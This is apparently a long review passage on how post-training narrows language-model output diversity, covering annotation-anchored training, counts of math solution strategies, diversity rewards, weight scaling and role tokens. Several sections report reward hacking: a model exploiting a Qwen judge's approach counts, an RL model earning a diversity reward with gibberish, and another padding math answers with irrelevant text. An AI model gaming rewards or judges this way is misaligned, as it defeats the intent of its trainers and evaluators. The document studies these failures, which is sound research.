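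Yun and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning a model on plain instructions with no template. A reward model scored its best answers to general questions higher than those of the model trained and used with the template. They say its diversity matched what they got by removing the template, but this is true only of some tasks. On writing prompts, its gain in diversity was about 80% of the gain from removing the template, and on the two sets of short stories it was 31% and 18%.

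Base models usually get bare text, while chat models get a request formatted with a chat template. Some of the gap in the "Once upon a time" test may therefore come from the format instead of the weights. A fairer test would have the chat models continue the same bare opening.

### Keeping the base model's choices

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also tests a way to stop the narrowing before it starts. The method, *annotation-anchored training*, separates the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it. If z stands for the content of a response y to a request x, the aim is

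P(y | x) = ∫ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z) dz

where R is the base model's distribution over content and Q is the chat model's way of turning that content into a response. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning replaces both. Annotation-anchored training tries to keep R and replace only Q. It works like this:

1. Before post-training, another model adds short tags to each passage of the training text, such as its topic, location and characters. The base model learns to write the tags and then the passage.
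2. During supervised fine-tuning, each example answer also has tags. The training ignores the model's errors on the tags and corrects only its errors on the answer, so the model gets almost no pressure to prefer the tags that are common in the examples.
3. When a user makes a request, the model first writes tags and then a response that fits them. The user sees only the response.

For example, a model that happens to write the tags "Baghdad" and "Mir Hussein" then tells a story with a character named Mir Hussein. The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch and used the same entropy score for stories as before.

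| Model | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same model without writing tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |
| Share of the gap closed | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of about 85% comes from the largest model, where the entropy gap shrank from 1.68 to 0.26. Because entropy is logarithmic, the percentage is different when measured in numbers of labels. If the unit is bits, which the paper uses in a related test, the effective number of labels per attribute was about 377 for the base model, 118 after ordinary fine-tuning and 315 with the new method, so the new method closed about 76% of the gap. The method also scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on three other sets of prompts, where the researchers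 used embeddings instead of labels. Accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.5 percentage points.

When GPT-5.4 labeled the stories from the largest model, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning at a temperature of 1 was 0.71 instead of 1.42, so the gain may be smaller than it first appears. The models are also tiny by current standards, and their stories aren't always sensible. In one printed example, the crime rate soars, medicine declines and "the cities grew strange" within a few lines. The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning, so we don't know whether the variety would last through preference training or reinforcement learning. The tags also have to be there from the start. Adding them only during post-training gave the 1-billion-parameter model a score of 7.06, not far above the 6.64 from ordinary fine-tuning, so the method can't easily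 repair an existing chat model.

The most telling result on whether variety was lost or suppressed came when the trained models skipped the tags. With the same weights, the largest model scored 8.30 when it wrote tags first and 7.01 when it didn't, which is close to the score from ordinary fine-tuning. A user who saw only the stories written without tags would have had little reason to suspect that the model could produce the ones it wrote with them.

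## Counting distinct strategies in mathematical solutions

Some of a base model's apparent variety in fiction may come from bad writing, and no program can separate real variety from bad writing. Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because a competition question has one right answer, so researchers can discard the wrong solutions and count the methods among the rest. Methods are also easier to tell apart than plots, since many have names, such as induction or coordinate geometry. The embedding scores for Olmo 3 did not settle whether post-training makes correct answers more alike in method or only in layout, and counting methods can help answer that.

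### One tower, two methods

*Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a counting problem as an example. A child has two red, three blue and four green cubes, identical except for color, and builds a tower of eight, leaving one cube out. How many different towers are possible? The first and last solutions below follow the two human strategies listed in the paper. The middle one is an invented rewording of the first.

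| Solution | Method |
|---|---|
| Put the unused cube on top. Each tower becomes one arrangement of all nine cubes, so there are 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260. | Bijection |
| Line up all nine cubes and ignore the last. Red can take 2 of the 9 places in 36 ways and blue 3 of the other 7 in 35 ways, and 36 × 35 = 1,260. | Bijection, reworded |
| The unused cube is red, blue or green, so there are 8!/(3! × 4!) + 8!/(2! × 2! × 4!) + 8!/(2! × 3! × 3!) = 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. | Cases |

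A bijection is a one-to-one match between two sets. In this problem, each tower of eight cubes matches one arrangement of nine, because the tower determines which cube is missing and so can be completed in only one way. We can therefore count the arrangements of nine instead. The rewording uses the same insight and reaches the same answer with different arithmetic. The solution by cases doesn't use the insight, but it looks more like the first solution than the rewording does, because it and the first solution both contain many factorials.

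Even in mathematics, people can disagree about which strategy a solution uses. GPT-5.4 solved the problem by starting with all 6,561 ways to color eight positions with three colors and subtracting those that use too many cubes of one color. Yang and colleagues counted this as the method of cases. Many mathematicians would call it inclusion–exclusion and treat it as a third method.

### How rewording fools the usual measures

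Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, call variety in method *approach-level diversity*. On their definition, two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the problem is set up, such as defining a helper function or substituting directly
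- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or classical geometry without them

To test whether people can apply this definition, the researchers took 20 problems from MATH, a widely used collection of competition-style problems, and picked four pairs of model-written solutions for each. They labeled half of the 80 pairs as sharing an approach. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees then judged the pairs, with two people judging each one.

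The two people agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% for algebra but 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. After correcting for chance agreement, the 67% becomes about 0.33, no better than agreement on the deliberately hard comparisons of stories. So in algebra, methods are easier to agree on than story plots, but this may not hold for problems like the cube tower.

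Lee and colleagues then tested two common measures, the overlap of two-word sequences and the distance between embeddings. They rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These small changes pushed pairs with the *same* approach further apart than the original pairs with *different* approaches. Also changing the whole presentation from wordy to compact made little further difference.

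The comparison is slightly unfair because only the same-approach pairs were rewritten. Rewriting the different-approach pairs would presumably have made those less similar too. The test therefore shows that rewording can affect the measures more than a change of method does, but the measures may still contain some information about methods.

The measures also work less well because correct solutions to the same problem share so much text. These solutions restate the conditions, set up the same quantities and format the answer the same way. In the median problem, a word in a correct solution appeared, on average, in about 61% of the correct solutions. Both measures were worse at detecting a change of approach when this overlap was high. Such overlap is also why a good null comparison was so important in the similarity surveys.

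Another test by Lee and colleagues is less convincing. They built pairs of four-solution sets in which one set covered one more approach than the other, and checked whether each of five measures scored that set higher. The measures did well when the sets covered one and two approaches, but much worse when they covered two and three or three and four. They conclude that the measures miss finer differences.

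Arithmetic could explain much of that drop. Four solutions make six pairs. The number of pairs that differ in approach is zero with one approach, four with two approaches split evenly, five with three approaches, and six with four. Going from two approaches to three, or from three to four, therefore adds only one differing pair, which would be hard to detect even with a fairly good measure.

### A language model as the judge

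To count approaches in thousands of solutions, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the correct ones into groups and told it to put solutions together when in doubt. GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It made two mistakes on the 64 pairs where both people agreed.

These figures also imply that the judge did poorly on the 16 pairs that people disagreed about. An overall score of 85% means 12 mistakes, so ten were on the disputed pairs, and the judge matched the researchers' decision on only six of them. Sixteen pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the right label is debatable for all of them. Still, the judge is reliable for clear differences in method and should not be used to settle close calls. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5, it also matched 85% of the labels overall, but made more mistakes on the clear pairs and fewer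 on the disputed ones.

The judge sees only solutions that reach the right final answer, which removes most bad outputs but doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Lee and colleagues print six correct solutions by a Qwen3 base model to a problem about a triangle with sides of 9, 12 and 15. Two of them put the right angle at the wrong corner but still get the right answer because they never use that angle. If the judge sometimes counts confused reasoning as a separate approach, the base model's count will be somewhat too high.

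### More varied text, fewer approaches

The main experiment tests whether reinforcement learning reduces the number of approaches, and whether an added reward for diversity can prevent this. Lee and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on MATH for 100 steps. The ordinary training method, GRPO, rewards correct answers. The other versions also reward solutions whose embeddings, text or equations differ from those of the model's other attempts.

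The score is the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions. If approach i makes up a share pᵢ of a model's correct solutions, the expected number is approximately

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)¹⁶]

An approach that the model uses half the time is almost certain to appear and counts as 1, while one it uses 6% of the time counts as about 0.63. Lee and colleagues estimated the score from up to 64 solutions per problem, on 150 problems that every version of the smaller model could solve at least 16 times. Without a fixed number of correct solutions, a more accurate model would have more chances to show a second approach.

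The next table shows the number of approaches. Accuracy is the share of problems solved in one attempt on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems.

| Training | 3B accuracy | 3B approaches | 3B, average of three runs | 3B, Claude as judge | 7B approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 2.30 | | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 27.8% | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
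| With embedding reward | 26.5% | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| With text reward | 28.2% | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| With equation reward | 29.3% | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than its base model. This finding is well supported for the smaller model, where it held in the repeated runs and with either judge. The number of approaches also kept falling as training continued. After 200 steps, the smaller model's count was 1.45 with both ordinary reinforcement learning and the text reward.

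The evidence that the text reward does more harm than ordinary training is much weaker. The gap between 1.79 and 1.52 comes from one run and one judge. It almost disappears with Claude as the judge, and the difference between the three-run averages is about as large as the differences between individual runs. It is safer to conclude that none of the three rewards preserved the base model's approaches.

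Yet training with the text and equation rewards did keep up the measures it was meant to keep up. To see how, let α be the share of solution pairs with the same approach, S the average text distance between such pairs, and D the average distance between pairs with different approaches. The overall text diversity is

T = αS + (1 − α)D

Suppose α is 0.5, S is 0.5 and D is 0.7, so T is 0.6. If the model then uses one approach more often, raising α to 0.7, but also rewords its solutions enough to raise S to 0.7, T rises to 0.7. Something similar happened in training, where about 81% of the gain in text diversity between steps 25 and 100 came from greater differences between solutions with the same approach. The equation reward also made equations more varied, mostly among solutions with the same approach.

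Olmo's stories showed a similar pattern, but the evidence here is better because a judge counted the methods. The result also casts doubt on other work that measures variety in mathematics indirectly, often with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that base models catch up with their trained versions on this measure when k is large. But a model can score high with a single reliable method.

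*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* measures variety in mathematics with pass@k. It reports pass@128 scores 8 to 10 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model therefore solves more problems, but this doesn't show that it uses more methods. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) illustrates the difference with database queries. Two trained models had nearly the same pass@128, 73.7% and 74.8%, but one produced an average of 6.2 distinct correct strategies per question and the other 9.1.

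### Rewarding the judge's count

If rewarding varied text leads a model to reword the same approach, the obvious remedy is to reward different approaches directly. Lee and colleagues tried this with the smaller Qwen2.5 model. To save money, they used an open model, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, as the judge during training and kept GPT-5.2 for checking the results.

In the main version, the judge grouped the correct solutions to a problem by approach, and each solution in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n. Eight solutions in one group would receive about 0.35 each, or 2.8 in total, while eight solutions split into two groups of four would receive 0.5 each, or 4 in total. The model could therefore increase its total bonus by writing solutions that the judge would put in different groups.

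| Training | Approaches, Qwen judge (used in training) | Approaches, GPT judge (not used) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Judge reward, three versions | 1.66 to 1.79 | 1.43 to 1.50 |

According to GPT-5.2, all three versions of the reward left the model with fewer approaches than ordinary reinforcement learning did. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen in the base model and after ordinary training, but fewer in every model trained on Qwen's judgments. With the main version of the reward, the count fell by 38% according to GPT-5.2 and by 18% according to Qwen.

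Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the Qwen judge's preferences. The switch is good evidence for this, since a general loss of variety should have lowered both counts by similar amounts. But the exploitation had limited success. Even by the Qwen judge's count, the models ended well below the base model and about level with ordinary training. The reward mostly failed to increase variety, and some of the gain it did produce was probably not real. The experiment used only one small model, and a stronger judge might have been harder to exploit.

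Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, report a better result with a similar reward. They also had a language model sort solutions by method, and during training they gave correct solutions more weight when few other solutions used the same method. People then checked how many known human methods appeared among the correct solutions in 32 attempts at each of 20 difficult competition problems. The trained model covered more methods than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of five methods to all five.

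This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' result less than it seems. Hu and colleagues fixed the number of attempts, not the number of correct solutions. If the original model solved a problem twice in 32 attempts, it could show at most two methods, while a more accurate model would have many more chances to show different ones. The check also compares the trained model only with the chat model it started from, so it doesn't show whether the reward preserved more methods than ordinary reinforcement learning would have, or how many the base model had.

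### Four chat models and 217 human strategies

Yang and colleagues asked current chat models for as many methods as they could find, whereas the solutions discussed so far came from asking for one answer many times. They chose 80 problems from American school competitions and collected solutions from Art of Problem Solving, a website where enthusiasts post their work. They sorted these solutions by their decisive step into 217 *strategy families*, an average of 2.7 per problem. When two pairs of people independently sorted solutions to 30 of the problems, they agreed 93% of the time.

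Each model received every problem twice, once with a request for a solution and once with a request for "MULTIPLE DISTINCT strategies." The second prompt explained that a change in algebra, order or level of detail doesn't make a new strategy. GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model labeled the 924 resulting solutions, and people settled the 184 cases where the two disagreed.

| Model | Problems solved with the plain request | Valid strategies found | Human strategies among them |
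|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 184 | 150 (69%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 152 | 128 (59%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 151 | 130 (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 110 | 100 (46%) |
| All four together | | 225 | 175 (81%) |

The total of 225 is the sum of two figures in the paper, which doesn't state the total itself. Together, the models found 175 of the human strategies and 50 valid ones that weren't in the human set.

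Yang and colleagues conclude that the models find substantially fewer strategies than people do. The results don't support that as a general claim, because the study compares one reply from one model with the collected work of a community. Few people would post every method listed for a problem, and Yang and colleagues didn't ask any individual for all the methods they could think of. Together, the four models found slightly more strategies than the website had, 225 compared with 217. NoveltyBench's comparison of one model with eight people has the same problem.

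The human set is also incomplete. For 13 of the problems, the website had only one strategy, and the models together found 15 more. The study counts a strategy as new if it is missing from the collected solutions, even if mathematicians already know it. In one problem, a walker moves one step left or right after each of eight coin tosses, and the task is to find the probability that the walker reaches position 4. Gemini used the reflection principle, which pairs each path that reaches 4 and ends below it with a path that ends above 4. Yang and colleagues labeled this strategy as new, although it is a standard textbook method.

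The four models together found only 38 of the 53 human strategies in geometry, compared with 36 of 37 in algebra. Claude found the fewest in geometry, 16 of the 53. The geometry set left out problems that came with a diagram, so trouble reading diagrams can't explain the gap between the two subjects.

Asking for several strategies also lowered Claude's accuracy. It solved 76 of the 80 problems with the plain request, but found at least one correct solution to only 69 when asked for several. The other models' accuracy hardly changed.

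Small differences between the models mean little, partly because the labels are uncertain. In a sample of solutions on which both AI labelers agreed, a person chose the same strategy about 85% of the time. The problems and their human solutions are also public, so the models may have seen many of them in training. That would make the models look better at finding methods than they are on new problems.

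### Repeating the request

To see how much a single reply misses, Yang and colleagues ran the same request twice more on 20 of the problems, which have 55 human strategies in total.

| Model | Human strategies, one run | Human strategies, three runs | All valid strategies, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 39 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28 | 38 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 35 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 30 | 33 |

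The paper emphasizes that even the strongest model, Gemini, found only 39 of the 55 human strategies, or 71%. But after three runs, Gemini had also found 15 other valid strategies, for a total of 54, almost as many as the website. The model and the community therefore differed mainly in which strategies they found, rather than how many.

The reruns added ten human strategies for DeepSeek and seven for GPT, so their single replies left out methods they could produce. The second rerun added less than the first for every model except Claude. The gains may well be shrinking, but three runs of one prompt can't show where they would stop. A different prompt, such as one asking for a geometric solution, might produce other strategies.

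### Rare methods and missing methods

Lee and colleagues asked for one solution at a time and Yang and colleagues asked for a list, so both results could hold for the same model, as they did with the airports. But no model went through both tests. Yang and colleagues also didn't ask a base model for a list, so their study can't show whether post-training changed the number of methods a model can list.

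The way Lee and colleagues built their problem set is evidence against the idea that post-training completely removes a model's ability to use different strategies. GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each problem, and Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, tried each one eight times. The researchers kept an approach if at least one attempt gave the right answer, and kept a problem if at least three different approaches remained. Both models had been through post-training, yet GPT-5.2 could still name several methods and Qwen3-4B could still carry them out.

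This applies only to problems that passed the filter, about a third of those in MATH. Only nine of the 1,319 simpler school problems from GSM8K passed, so when a model always solves such a problem the same way, there may be no reasonable alternative. The approaches came from GPT-5.2, so Qwen's success shows that it could follow a suggested method but not that it could think of one itself.

That last objection doesn't apply to a smaller test, in which GPT-4o mini suggested its own approaches and then followed them. When the researchers took the most common answer among 16 solutions, accuracy was 67.4% if all 16 used one approach and 69.8% if they were spread over four. The gain is small, but it suggests that the model's alternatives were different enough to be useful. When GPT-5.2 suggested the approaches, accuracy rose more, from 65.2% to 71.6%.

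We can't tell from any of this what happened to the missing approaches in the Qwen2.5 models that Lee and colleagues trained. By counting approaches in 16 solutions, we can't distinguish an approach that has become rare from one that has disappeared. If an approach falls from 6% of a model's correct solutions to 1%, its contribution to the score drops from 0.63 to 0.15. That change alone would account for nearly the whole fall from 2.30 to 1.79, even though the model could still use the approach.

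A better test would record which of the base model's methods survive training, as well as how many methods each model has. Moussa and colleagues did this for database queries. They identified each strategy from the structure of the query, so they didn't need a language model as a judge. They took 128 samples per question before and after training with ordinary reinforcement learning and three alternatives. On the main set of questions, only 34% to 39% of the base model's correct strategies appeared again after training. In some cases, the trained model mainly used a strategy that the base model had rarely used, so reinforcement learning doesn't always strengthen a strategy that was already common.

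Even these figures overstate the loss, because a second set of 128 samples from the untrained model would also miss some of the strategies in its first set, especially those that had appeared only once. Subtracting those chance misses would show how much training removed from ordinary samples. To find out whether the removed strategies were lost or only suppressed, researchers would still have to ask the trained model for another way to solve the problem.

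## Changing the model instead of the prompt

Researchers can also change the model itself, either its weights or its *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers as it writes. If a small change makes a chat model produce good ideas that it rarely produced before, the model must already have been capable of them, and the variety was suppressed. If it takes extensive retraining, researchers can't tell whether the variety was suppressed or was lost and then relearned.

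I would judge the size of a change by how much information it adds to the model. Multiplying every weight by 1.1 alters the whole model but adds no information about plots, while fine-tuning a few weights on thousands of stories could add a lot. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* restores some of the chat model's layers to their base-model weights. This requires no training, but it isn't a small change by this standard, because the restored weights may supply the missing variety. The method's success suggests that certain layers cause much of the loss of variety, but it doesn't show that the rest of the chat model had kept that variety.

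Karouzos and colleagues place the collapse in the model's weights, which leaves open how many of them would have to change. Writing tags first made the output of the models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* more varied, but those models had been trained for this. For an ordinary chat model, the test is whether a small change to the weights produces new ideas that also make sense, because a damaged model writes unusual text too.

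### Strengthening selected weights

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, made this kind of change to six chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads ten creative prompts, such as "Surprise me," and ten uncreative ones, such as "Be precise."
2. Each weight gets an importance score for each set of prompts.
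3. In each layer, the method selects the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the uncreative ones. The cutoff ranges from the top 1% to the top 20%.
4. It multiplies the selected weights by 1 + α, where α is at most 2.

The importance score is

Sᵢⱼ = Σ |Wᵢⱼ| × |xⱼ|

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight, xⱼ is the activation it multiplies, and the sum runs over every token in the prompts. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has an average input of 4 during the creative prompts and 2 during the others. It scores 2 and 1 per token, so a cutoff of 1.5 for both sets would select it. A weight of 3 with the same inputs would score 12 and 6. It would rank near the top both times, and the method would leave it alone.

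The change adds very little information. The researchers picked the best of fewer than 200 combinations of settings for each model and gave the models no example answers.

They compared it with *activation steering*, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the activations during generation. To find the vector, they scored the model's own answers to a word test and subtracted the average activations of the lowest-scoring quarter from those of the highest-scoring quarter.

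The word test requires ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and the score is the average distance between their embeddings. On average, the models reached the 94.1st percentile of human scores with the scaled weights, 93.9 with activation steering, and 87.9 with a prompt that included creative examples. The next table shows how repetitive the models were on this test and two others, in which they suggested uses for everyday objects and invented game show challenges.

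| Measure | Unchanged model | Activation steering | Scaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten most frequent words | 25.5% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Similarity among uses for objects | baseline | 6.6% lower | 2.4% lower |
| Similarity among game show challenges | baseline | 3.0% lower | 5.5% lower |

Before the change, a list of ten words contained about 2.6 of the model's ten favorites, which often included "galaxy" and "xylophone." Scaling the weights reduced this to about 1.5, a fall of 10.2 percentage points. The researchers recalculated the favorites after each change, so the models hadn't just replaced their old favorites with new ones. Scaling also raised the entropy of the words by 0.59 nats, making the effective number of words about 1.8 times as high. Activation steering made it about 1.5 times as high.

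In this test, the words are the chosen items, so new words count as new ideas in a narrow sense. But the words don't have to make sense together, and nouns drawn at random from a dictionary would probably score well, so almost any change that makes the model less predictable might raise the score. Schapiro and colleagues didn't compare their method with scaling up an equal number of randomly chosen weights. That comparison would show whether the selection matters. In one variant, they also excluded weights that were important for factual questions. This roughly halved the number of selected weights, yet the word scores rose slightly, so the method may not select weights very precisely.

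The other two tests require ideas. In ratings by 720 people, the scaled weights raised originality by about 0.4 standard deviations on both tests, while activation steering did not reliably improve it. One highly rated answer turns a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out the pages and gluing in strips of wood, which is coherent but not very practical. Ratings of usefulness fell, and accuracy on a test of general knowledge dropped by about 3 percentage points.

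However, those ratings are for individual answers, so they don't measure variety. The evidence on variety is the small drop in embedding similarity, which is hard to interpret. In the ten-story example from the opening section, total collapse and total variety were only 0.15 apart. If the average similarity started at 0.80, a 5.5% reduction would be 0.044, or more than a quarter of that range, and a 2.4% reduction would be about an eighth. On the object test, activation steering also reduced similarity more than the scaled weights did, although people didn't find its answers more original. Uses for a brick are easy to label and count, so counting the ideas directly would be more informative than either measure.

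### Three copies of a model in conversation

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* reports a much more pessimistic result. In its standard setup, three copies of a chat model exchange messages for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic or goal. Each copy receives recent messages and some older ones retrieved from memory.

The researchers computed an embedding for each block of ten rounds. They defined *within-run diversity* as the cosine distance between a block and the first block of the same conversation, and *cross-run diversity* as the average distance between blocks at the same point in separate conversations. They ran 15 long conversations, three with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Within-run diversity averaged only 0.19 in the second half of these conversations.

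They then tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds, and found that none reliably restored coherent variety. Most left the model unchanged and altered the temperature, the prompt, the memory, the number of copies or the mix of models. Three tests used models with different weights or activations:

- Two community versions of open models, with fewer refusals, also produced narrow conversations. But they were still chat models, and the researchers compared them with other models instead of the ones they came from.
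- Activation steering made a Llama model less inclined to agree with people, without a clear effect on diversity. This doesn't contradict the *CreativityNeuro* results, because the steering targeted agreement, not variety.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded a Qwen model for saying something different. It was the only intervention that significantly increased cross-run diversity.

Most conditions had just three conversations per model, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects. Three conversations give only three pairs to compare, and the pairs overlap because each conversation belongs to two of them. In a separate check, the average standard error of cross-run diversity was 0.066 with three conversations and 0.033 with six. With three conversations per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 0.09, so an intervention could raise diversity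 by more than 0.1 without producing a clear result.

One of the prompts explicitly told the models to be diverse. With that prompt, within-run diversity rose by 0.02 to 0.09 in all four models tested, but no single increase was significant. The average increase was 0.054, with a standard error of about 0.019 if the four estimates are independent. This calculation singles out one of several prompts after the fact, so it isn't firm evidence that the instruction worked, but the lack of a reliable effect doesn't show that the instruction had no effect.

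The study also provides little evidence on whether post-training removed variety, because it didn't test any base models. A single model continuing from its own output leveled off in a similar way. The researchers suggest that models increasingly copy patterns from earlier in the conversation, and the team found parts of a Llama model that do this. If this copying is the main cause, the output of base models might narrow too.

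### How nonsense earns a diversity reward

The reinforcement learning experiment shows why coherence matters. At each step, the Qwen model wrote six candidate messages, and each received the reward

r = 0.7 ln(1 − s_recent + ε) + 0.3 ln(1 − s_early + ε)

where s_recent is the message's similarity to recent messages, s_early is its similarity to the first three rounds, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Nothing in the reward measures quality. A separate penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its original behavior, but it wasn't strong enough to keep the text readable.

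The printed excerpts are mostly gibberish. In one conversation, the model repeats "next step" in English and Chinese among fragments of code. In another, it keeps coming back to the word "mathematical." These two kinds of nonsense have different embeddings, so cross-run diversity rose by 0.26 even though neither conversation contained any ideas.

Within-run diversity also rose, by 0.40, because nonsense is very different from the ordinary opening text. When the researchers measured distance from the second block instead of the first, the increase shrank to 0.09 and was no longer significant. The output had moved far from the opening text early on and then mostly stayed there.

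Nonsense can also lower these scores. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 2, Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words, but its cross-run diversity fell from 0.45 to 0.02. A likely explanation is that random words from across the vocabulary average out to much the same embedding in every conversation. The scores can therefore mislead in either direction unless someone also reads the text.

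*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a related failure on school math problems. A model trained for both correct answers and diversity learned to solve the problem and then add random text. When the researchers gave diversity credit only for text related to the question, the model added irrelevant text that looked related. The padding stopped when a reward model judged the whole response. Even this fix may not be enough, because the model trained on a judge's count of mathematical approaches learned to exploit the judge.

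### Training with numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines a diversity reward with several safeguards. The training method, MoDA, gives the model a *mode token*, which in practice is a short instruction such as "You are role 3." The number has no meaning at first. During training, the model answers each request once in each of six roles, and each answer earns a diversity reward based on its distance from the most similar of the other five:

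dᵢ = min (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)) / 2, over all j ≠ i

If five roles answer "navy" and the sixth answers "turquoise," only the sixth gets credit. If credit were based on average distance, the five identical answers would get some too.

An answer receives this reward only if its quality score passes a threshold:

τ = s_min + α(s_max − s_mean)

The three scores are the lowest, highest and average quality of five answers from the original model. If they are 2, 7 and 5, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. There are also penalties for excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

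The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 requests, including 2,000 from the collection behind *Artificial Hivemind*. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and the trained model gave 40. The original model gave 16 when used with the random-string prompt, so the prompt didn't help here.

The next table shows embedding diversity and quality before and after training. Each test has its own quality scale, so only the changes are comparable.

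| Test | Diversity, without reasoning | Quality, without reasoning | Diversity, with reasoning | Quality, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.22 to 0.47 | 4.58 to 5.47 | 0.26 to 0.80 | 4.90 to 3.39 |
| Scientific hypotheses | 0.14 to 0.55 | 4.03 to 3.80 | 0.16 to 0.88 | 3.93 to 3.71 |
| Ideas for future papers | 0.16 to 0.18 | 4.25 to 3.96 | 0.14 to 0.19 | 3.79 to 3.68 |
| *Artificial Hivemind* requests | 0.13 to 0.48 | not measured | 0.14 to 0.91 | not measured |

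The best result is on NoveltyBench without reasoning, where both diversity and quality rose. The results with reasoning are less convincing. A diversity of 0.91 means an average cosine similarity of 0.09 between answers, about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers to *unrelated* requests, though with different embeddings. Answers that different may no longer answer the question. Quality on NoveltyBench also fell by almost a third.

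The paper claims higher diversity and quality at once on the *Artificial Hivemind* requests, but only the diversity score comes from answers written with roles. The "quality" score is the model's accuracy on general tests without roles, so it doesn't show whether the varied answers were any good.

A further comparison shows which parts of the method matter.

| Version | Diversity | Accuracy with roles |
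|---|---|---|
| Original model, no roles | 0.132 | not applicable |
| Original model told its role | 0.145 | 56.6% |
| Trained for quality only | 0.131 | 61.8% |
| Trained for diversity only | 0.993 | 10.7% |
| Full reward, one role | 0.239 | 69.9% |
| Full reward, six roles | 0.257 | 71.6% |

The instruction had almost no effect without training, and training only for diversity ruined the answers. The six roles seem to matter less than the method's name suggests, since training with a single role achieved about 86% of the full method's gain over the original model. The full method's diversity is lower here than the 0.48 in the main results, possibly because the models in this comparison trained for half as long. If so, the reassuring accuracy of 71.6% may not apply to the more varied version that trained for longer.

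### New items or new styles

The printed examples suggest the gains are partly in ideas and partly in style. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples. The trained model named a different book in each of its six roles, including *The Great Gatsby* and *The Night Circus*. This is diversity of ideas, although one of the six, a recent crime novel by Michael Connelly, fits the request less well.

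Asked for a rum cocktail, the original model gave three piña coladas and three margaritas, which are normally made with tequila. The trained model gave a mojito and five less common drinks, including the "Midnight Mallard" and the "Phantom of the Caribbean." All six contain lime juice, and three also contain dark rum and pineapple. The presentation varies much more than the recipes. In one role, the model tells a story about a ghost ship, and in another it speaks as the archivist of an imaginary world.

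When asked for a random reply to a chess opening, two roles gave the same long analysis and chose the same move, and another suggested a move for the wrong side. So the roles don't always produce different answers, and the quality threshold doesn't exclude every mistake. The trained model's metaphors about time cover a larger area in the researchers' two-dimensional plot, but like the original plot of time metaphors, it can't show how many different ideas there are. Apart from the shades of blue, the researchers report embedding scores and a classifier's judgments rather than counts of ideas.

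### What the size of each change implies

| Method | Size of the change | Coherence | What the diversity figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled weights | A few settings, chosen with 20 prompts and a word test | Readable, but less useful | Words, and embeddings of short answers |
| Reward for distance in conversations | Continuous training for 200 rounds | Mostly nonsense | Embeddings of ten-round blocks |
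| Numbered roles | About 240,000 answers during training | Usually good without reasoning, doubtful with it | Mostly embeddings, plus a count of shades of blue |

The scaled weights are the best evidence here that variety was suppressed, at least for single words. A handful of settings can't contain hundreds of nouns, so the words came from the model. For uses of objects and game show challenges, there is better evidence that the answers were more original than that there were more ideas. Schapiro and colleagues also tested only chat models, so they can't show that post-training suppressed the variety.

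The failed reward in the conversations supports neither reading. The model could easily earn the reward with nonsense, so the training did little to encourage new ideas, whether or not the model had any.

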